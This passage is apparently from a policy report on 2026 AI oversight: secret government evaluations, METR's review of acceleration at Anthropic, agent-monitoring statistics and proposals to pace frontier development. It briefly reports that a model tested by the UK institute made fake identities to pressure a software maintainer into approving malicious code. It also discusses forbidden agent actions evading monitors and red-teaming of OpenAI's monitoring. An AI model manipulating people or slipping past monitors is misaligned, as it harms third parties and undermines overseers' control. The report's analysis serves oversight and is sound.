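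*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point could matter to any ally that wants to run its own tests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 6 December 2026) reports on the agency's role in growing alarm over encryption and compares the situation to a secret regulatory regime.

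### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The White House has argued that aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret, according to TechRadar. It has a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since they then cannot end up in training data. A government test might also include unpatched software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers.

The case for hiding the threshold is weaker but still reasonable. If the threshold were 70%, a company that knew this could tune its model to score 68%. A foreign government could also learn how much hacking ability the NSA considers dangerous. Hiding the rules of the review protects much less, because the leading AI companies have already seen them.

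| Kept from the public | What secrecy protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The validity of the test and details of unrepaired flaws | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions |
| Threshold | Protection against models tuned to score just below it | Developers cannot plan, and nobody outside can tell if it moves |
| Rules of the review | Security arrangements, if the text describes them | Uninvited companies do not know what the government expects |
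| Trusted partners | Confidential customer lists | Nobody can check for favouritism |

A hidden threshold makes planning harder for a company whose next model might be covered. If the test questions were secret but the company knew the threshold was, for example, "can break into a defended company network without help in half of attempts", it could build a similar test, measure its own model and leave time for the review. Without knowing the threshold, it has to ask the government and wait. If the answer comes four weeks before a planned launch, the company may have to postpone the launch for its customers.

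Nobody outside the government can check its answer either. Suppose the classified test has 40 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and a model solves 21. Its score is 52.5%, but the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points because there are so few tasks, so the model's true success rate could be well below the threshold. A developer told only the verdict cannot know that the result was so close, and an outside statistician cannot point out the uncertainty. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could solve the problem, but does not require them to.

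The order gives companies no right to sue over a result they dispute. This matters because the events of June suggest that companies cannot safely ignore the result. A court could still review an export control or another compulsory measure based on the test, but Protect Democracy argues that secrecy hinders that review too, because courts cannot review an action they cannot identify.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warn that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let the companies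 shape the regulation in their own favour. The signatories range from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation.

The letter probably overstates the harm to small developers. The framework reportedly exempts open models, and it would not cover many companies with less advanced systems, so few small developers would have to go through a review. They lose more from not knowing how to become a trusted partner. A small security company that gets a powerful model two months after a larger rival may lose customers to that rival, and it cannot find out why the government preferred the other company. Start-ups with closed models approaching the frontier are in the worst position, because they may soon have to follow rules that their competitors helped to edit.

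Secrecy can also hide gaps in the test. By late August, OpenAI and two outside evaluators had published detailed accounts of the July attack on Hugging Face. Semafor reported that pressure on the White House to publish its framework grew after the attack. Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts the published accounts with the government's silence, since evaluators cannot know whether the official test covers the same kind of failure. The leaked details suggest that it might not, because the attack took place during internal testing and the framework deals mainly with models that are almost ready for release. A test of whether a model can hack also does not measure whether it will hack without being asked.

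The two sides disagree about less than the lawsuit suggests. The coalition accepts that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, and Protect Democracy never asked for the benchmark. The administration could therefore publish the procedure and keep the questions and the threshold classified. Instead, it told the plaintiff that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting high-stakes AI results on trust in institutions instead of verifiable evidence. A list of reviewed models, published some months after each release, would provide some of that evidence without helping anyone pass the test.

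### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight but sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. The accord applies to the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, while the June order applies to the model. Focusing on the developer has an advantage in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because a board or an auditor can ask about a model that is months from release.

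Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises, as the missing safety policies after the Seoul summit show. Six companies are easier to monitor than the 20 that made the Seoul promise, and an outside audit produces evidence that a promise alone does not. But if an auditor finds a serious failure, the accord leaves the company to decide how to fix it. A promise gains legal force only if the company repeats it in a document covered by law, such as the safety framework that California requires.

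### Two bills, two kinds of threshold

Congress could make some of these duties compulsory. The pending FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require audits and incident reports, give the federal government emergency authority, and override state law. Its threshold is also 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

A public compute threshold solves most of the problems that secrecy creates. A developer can calculate in advance whether a model is covered, and can challenge a regulator who miscalculates. But the bill would cover Birch and not Elm, even though Elm is better at hacking. It would also miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, as the state laws do.

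A statutory emergency power could improve on what happened in June, when the Commerce Department had to stretch an export-control power to stop the release of two models. A statute can define an emergency, set how long an order lasts and specify how a company can challenge it. But if the power covered only models above the compute threshold, officials would have to use export controls again to stop a dangerous model trained with less compute.

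Although the thresholds match, federal pre-emption would stop the states from changing their definitions, for example by lowering the threshold as Anthropic has proposed. Only Congress could then make such changes, and it revises statutes slowly.

Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S.5061, would replace the order's voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This would supply the statute that Just Security considers necessary for a compulsory system, and base a legal duty on a direct measurement of danger. It would also make the secrecy harder to defend. Companies can accept a hidden threshold in a voluntary programme, but it is unfair to penalise a developer for not submitting a model that it had no way of knowing was covered. Congress could avoid this by requiring every developer above a public compute or spending threshold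 to submit its models, and using the classified test only to decide what happens next.

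## 2026: checking performance inside the companies

A law requiring companies to submit their best models for testing works only if someone outside each company knows which models it has. Public rankings mostly cover released models, so a company can build a record-setting model and use it for its own research before anyone outside knows about it.

### Six conditions for verifying a score

Suppose the public record is still Birch's 78%. In March, Birch's developer finishes Juniper, an invented successor that scores 84%, and gives it to its engineers. Customers get it in September. To confirm the 84% and keep the result current, an outside tester has to do six things:

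1. Find out that Juniper exists. Otherwise Birch remains the official record holder for six months.
2. Test the right version. If the developer keeps training Juniper over the summer, the March score will not describe the model that customers get.
3. Elicit its full ability. With a poor harness, Juniper might score 70% and seem weaker than Birch.
4. Use held-out questions, so that Juniper cannot have memorised the answers.
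5. Repeat the test on a schedule, because new versions and better harnesses can raise the score.
6. Publish enough for others to check the result, including the version, the test settings and the margin of error.

Some of these conditions conflict. If the questions stay secret, other researchers cannot check them for faults. A tester can reduce this problem by retiring part of the test each year and publishing the old questions with the models' answers. It is easier to check whether the released model is the version that was tested. The developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that doesn't reveal them. If the tested and released models have the same hash, their weights are the same, although the harness and safeguards may differ.

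Missing an unreleased model can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's released models alone could be consistent with steady progress and a single jump at Mythos. That pattern no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR dated those models by when each became available to most Anthropic employees. A law could require companies to report that date.

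### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release, but only by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. NIST announced an expansion of the agreements in May 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). CAISI can give a developer feedback in time to fix problems or add safeguards before launch.

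These agreements let CAISI learn about unreleased models, but a developer could submit the model it plans to sell and leave out a stronger one it uses only internally. Private feedback also doesn't help outsiders check a score. CAISI has published some results, including a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission because anyone can download the weights. Other testers can also use those weights to repeat the tests years later on exactly the same models, which they usually can't do with models that run only on a company's servers.

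In July 2026 NIST launched a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, to test models on data that developers never see. Volunteer data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, while volunteer model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish a leaderboard that gives the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each eligible model.

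The programme's strengths are therefore its held-out data and its publication of results. It is less suited to finding the frontier, because companies choose whether to take part and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. According to NIST's announcement, it started with results for one model on three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A record on such a leaderboard would reveal little about a model's general ability. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, covering leading industry models as well as academic and open ones, but has not set dates for the later phases.

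The UK AI Security Institute has a better record of repeated testing. By the time it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, it had tested more than 30 leading models over about two years. Repeated testing revealed that models succeeded about half the time on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. These figures are averages across models, so a regulator applying a moving threshold would still need each model's results to identify the record holder. The institute also depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

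Testers who give a model realistic tools to bring out its full ability can also give it a way to affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic reported that, in a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person who maintains software on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. Anthropic's account is summarised alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

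### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to AI doing AI research.

The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to run the unreleased models, so it relied on scores from Anthropic's own tests.

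METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. The estimates vary considerably with the method.

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
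| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Measuring speed with a capability index has this weakness because equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability.

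METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later increase look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outsiders can roughly check the industry-wide figure against Epoch AI's public index. The top score rose by 13.7 points in the 13 months from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, or about 12.6 points a year. It then rose by about 15.7 points in the 11 months to GPT-6 Astra, or about 17 a year, which is roughly 1.4 times as fast. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation uses only three models, but it makes some acceleration across the industry more believable. The calculation cannot confirm the higher figure for Anthropic.

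### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this project. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, discovering methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Because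 easy ideas run out, the real requirement may now be about ten times as much.

Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. This fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack. Researchers who can set up experiments faster may still have to wait for computers to run them.

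Experiments also provide a different explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the equation

*software progress ∝ L<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup>*

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *K* is the compute used for research. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples its research compute. Labour alone would speed up progress by a factor of 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, and compute by 4<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.9. Together they make progress four times as fast. An analyst who left out research compute would credit AI with the entire gain.

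Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's confidence about *training* compute doesn't resolve this objection, because a company can run many more small experiments without growing its main training runs any faster. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests. Settling the question would require several years of data on Anthropic's research compute.

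### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, a model development programme meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research, not from more compute or other inputs.

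In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that it had passed 2 overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. With data this uncertain, a result of 1.97 gives almost no reason to think that a company is below a threshold of 2. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was further away.

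*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

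In its stock-market filing in November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. This is plausible but not certain, partly because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. If progress before October 2025 averaged 14 index points a year but the fastest sustained rate was 16, growth of 26.6 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.7 times the fastest rate. The policy would count only the second figure, which falls short of 2.

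### What a reader can rely on

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, but METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, key intermediate measurements, and details of possible bottlenecks.

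Readers can therefore check some of METR's conclusions better than others. They can examine METR's reasoning about the capability index, and the public scores from other companies point the same way. They have to take the 80% figure largely on trust because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers must largely trust the finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers that finding significant. A legislator could reasonably use the assessment to justify closer monitoring but would struggle to defend a strict limit on research that relied on the redacted parts.

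METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a staff survey that had too few participants and did not ask detailed enough questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because later evidence supported it, including METR's own tests of the model. METR could find such mistakes because Anthropic had shared non-public material, including the survey questions and some results of internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

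METR also disclosed reasons for caution about its own work. One member of the autumn team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The team also did not fully agree on the main estimate. Disclosing these things makes an evaluator more credible, but METR's independence still depends partly on companies continuing to give it access.

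A second group of evaluators would help more than further reassurance from the first. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If two groups examined the same secret evidence separately and reached similar estimates, readers would depend much less on either group's judgement, though they would still depend on Anthropic to provide complete data.

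### Three measurements of research inside a company

Anthropic published three measurements in September 2026 that it wants other frontier developers to adopt: the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. A regulator could learn from them that a company's internal models are likely to set records faster, or that the company is losing track of what its agents do. They measure how a company works, so they cannot show that a model has set a record.

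To measure how much of its research AI does, Anthropic uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, the AI does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous.

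Anthropic got these figures by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. A systematic mistake by the grader would affect every result. Outsiders could check the grades by having human experts rate a random sample of only 200 tasks. If the experts found that AI led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, enough to distinguish 26% from 15%. The outsiders would also have to confirm that Anthropic had not left important tasks out of the original collection.

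Counting tasks can also overstate AI's role, since fixing a graph and choosing the next model's design may each count as one task. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several indicators together because each has different weaknesses. These indicators include how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to equipment instead of staff.

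The oversight figures come from two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them.

A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. A tester could find out which by secretly planting forbidden actions among ordinary ones. If the monitor caught 150 of 200 planted actions, caught real ones at the same rate and raised no false alarms, about 7,000 forbidden actions would have got past it in August. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and found some in the system as it stood on 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny,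 OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A good result from July would also be weak evidence about a system that the company changed in August.

Anthropic reported that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute and research driven by AI used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that this does not mean only 6% of its effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Percentages from one week also cannot resolve the dispute between Tadepalli and METR, which depends on how total research compute grew over time.

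Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. No outside party has therefore confirmed the published figure of 6%, although it should be one of the easier figures to confirm. A company that reports on a single week could also choose a flattering one. Quarterly totals checked against its computing suppliers' records would prevent this.

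### "Trust but verify" in California

California's SB 53 already provides a legal basis for some of this reporting. Ziosi and colleagues, in a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describe the law as an attempt to escape a dilemma: legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Under the law, companies design and explain their own safety practices, and government bodies then check their claims.

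The checking half is much less developed. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California:

- strengthen the system of organisations that evaluate and assess AI
- make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and could cause progress to accelerate sharply

They also stress early decisions about which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. These choices affect what a regulator can verify. If a framework says only "we test for dangerous cyber abilities", an auditor can confirm that some test took place. To repeat the test and compare the score, the auditor needs the framework to name the test, the model version, the harness and the number of attempts.

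SB 53 could be most useful for finding unreleased models, because large developers normally file a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally. In the example, the state could learn about Juniper in the spring, provided Juniper's training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a summary need not contain a benchmark score, and the law does not require an outside evaluator to confirm it. Even Illinois's audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks may not reveal that a developer tested the wrong version of its model or failed to draw out the model's full ability.

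California would also have to find independent experts in a small field. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports. People who move between these jobs bring useful knowledge, but a state that wants credible audits needs rules for handling conflicts of interest like the one METR disclosed.

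### Confidentiality and internal records

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to improve their models faster. The second concern is serious even for someone who does not care about Anthropic's profits, because if publishing a training method helped every competitor in this way, outside scrutiny would speed up the development it was meant to monitor.

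But a company can disclose that it has set a record without explaining how. Rivals can learn from Juniper's score of 84% that such a score is possible, which may encourage them to spend more, but they can't learn from it how to train Juniper. The table shows one way to divide the information.

| Information | Who would get it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model has beaten the public record, and the date staff began using it | The public, after a short delay | The public record is out of date |
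| Exact scores, test settings and results on dangerous abilities | Regulators at once, with a summary for the public | Officials may need to require safeguards before release |
| Training methods, efficiency gains and forecasts | Vetted evaluators working inside the company | Rivals could copy them |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes a similar distinction among its indicators, some of which may be too sensitive to share with anyone except governments or outside auditors. Companies can protect some of the other information by delaying its publication. A company could publish a hash of an evaluator's full report immediately and the report itself a year later, when the methods it describes are less valuable. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had changed the text.

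Long delays would defeat the purpose of telling regulators. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the record can rise by 3.5 points between quarterly summaries, or by seven if that rate doubles. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, whether oversight happens is decided between an internal advance and its disclosure. In the example, Juniper may have been used for six months to help design the next model before customers first see it in September. A developer should therefore notify a regulator when staff begin using a record-setting model widely, without waiting for its release.

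Regulators would also need a right to see the evidence. METR, CAISI and the UK institute depend mainly on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models, and Anthropic could withdraw even a check METR had already planned. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and access, but the AI Act mostly doesn't cover models not yet on the market. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, including METR's unredacted findings. Congress could examine it in private without giving it to competitors. A subpoena would get the autumn's data, but companies would need a continuing duty to report for Congress to learn of the next internal record before it, too, was months old.

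## July to December 2026: proposals to hold development at a measured level

A company that has to report a new record can still start work on the next one. In the second half of 2026, AI researchers and a California senator made stricter proposals, under which companies would stop at some level, or advance more slowly, until safety work caught up. Supporters call this pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when companies in one country, or worldwide, develop AI above a specified level of capability.

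### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatures. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

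The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter also doesn't specify any of the four parts of a threshold: what to measure, where to draw the line, what happens when it is reached, and who checks.

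OpenAI already had a rule of this kind for itself, a pledge to pause development if a model reaches its "Critical" level until it can build better controls. Several outside safety experts told Fortune that July's attack on Hugging Face may have crossed that threshold. OpenAI has not confirmed this. A company with such a rule decides for itself whether the threshold has been crossed, and if it pauses, it alone bears the disadvantage while its rivals continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating even though both would gain from cooperation. A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing, but only if each company could verify that the others were obeying it.

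### Four ways to pace

Lifland and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development. Eight days after the letter, they published four options for the United States and called them tentative. They would start with the simplest and move to harder ones as the government became more capable. They believed the government could require pacing immediately, with almost no preparation.

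| Option | What companies would have to do | How it uses measured capability |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, including internal ones | To help decide when to begin |
| Minimum shares of compute | Use, for example, 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety work that they publish | To show whether the shares slow progress enough |
| Cap on research models | Automate AI research only with models below a set capability level | As the cap itself, although the suggested rule uses a model's age |
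| Risk ceiling | Keep risk below a limit, as judged by outside assessors | As evidence about risk |

Enforcing the pause does not require a capability test. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, and an auditor would only have to check that the chips were running those models.

Under the minimum shares in the table, a company with a million chips would have at most 50,000 left for private work on better models. Auditors would not have to decide whether a safety project also improved capabilities, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% set aside for safety and would gain little from hiding a valuable training method there. The government would track capabilities with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), preferably with some private benchmarks added, and adjust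 the shares. If the index is wrong by three points, the government can correct the shares at the next adjustment, whereas the same error under a fixed capability threshold could stop a company by mistake.

The suggested cap on research models would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, those models would be about 10 points behind the newest. If progress doubled in speed, the gap would grow to 21 points, so the rule gets stricter as AI improves faster. Age also can't saturate the way a benchmark does. But an auditor would need to know when each model finished training and what staff were using it for.

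The risk ceiling is the option that Lifland and colleagues consider ideal, although it takes the most preparation. It would reward a company for choosing a safer training method even if that method were ten times less efficient, which a rule about compute shares would not do. Their example of a limit is less than a 1% existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) per company per month. That is less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of

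*1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> ≈ 11%*

and three such companies, if their risks were independent, about 30%. Outside assessors would also have to estimate a probability for which no historical record exists. The proposal acknowledges that such subjective judgements leave room for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse the system.

### What pretraining loss measures

Pachocki suggested a different quantity in November, pretraining loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is

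*loss = −ln(p)*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15. A model that gives the right token a high probability therefore has a low loss, and one confident mistake can raise the average considerably.

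Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, here about 3.2. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same number as the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, disclosed OpenAI's own log-perplexity figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), while a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

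He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the many other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. Benchmarks for specific skills eventually stop being informative, but perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-3.5.

Loss also suits a rule about training better than a benchmark score does. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, so they can stop a run when it reaches an agreed limit, before the model becomes a product. Loss also reflects more efficient methods, unlike a count of operations. If a company reached the same loss with a sixth of the compute, a loss limit would still apply to the model. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a much better basis than compute alone.

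### Common limits and a condition for lifting them

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while, and thought it could build on the White House accord of September. OpenAI has not adopted the proposal as policy. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, points out that Pachocki doesn't specify the limit, the milestone or who would verify compliance.

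In a hypothetical agreement, four companies will stop at a loss of 0.70 until their monitoring systems catch 95% of forbidden actions that testers secretly plant among an AI agent's ordinary ones. One company reaches 0.70, plants 200 such actions and catches 186, or 93%. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above 95%. The company would want to continue, and its rivals would want it to wait. Like the limit itself, the condition for lifting it is a threshold that needs a precise test and someone independent to run it.

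*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, and a given loss does not correspond to any particular ability that a regulator could act on. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go, because part of any text is unpredictable.

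Models are hard to compare partly because companies divide text into tokens differently, as O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
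|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.90 per token, the first model would have crossed the limit and the second would not have. Measuring loss per character solves this, but the companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which would favour a model trained mostly on programming. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset. That body would have to keep the dataset secret and get access to models that companies had not finished training.

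The lack of a known link between loss and particular abilities is harder to fix. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risks for more than two decades, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, negotiators choosing between 0.72 and 0.68 would be guessing what the difference meant. They could still have good reasons to stop at the current level, because they at least know what current models can do.

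### A fall seven times as fast

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the new one. If negotiators chose 0.70 as a limit because it seemed distant, a company might reach it before they finished drafting.

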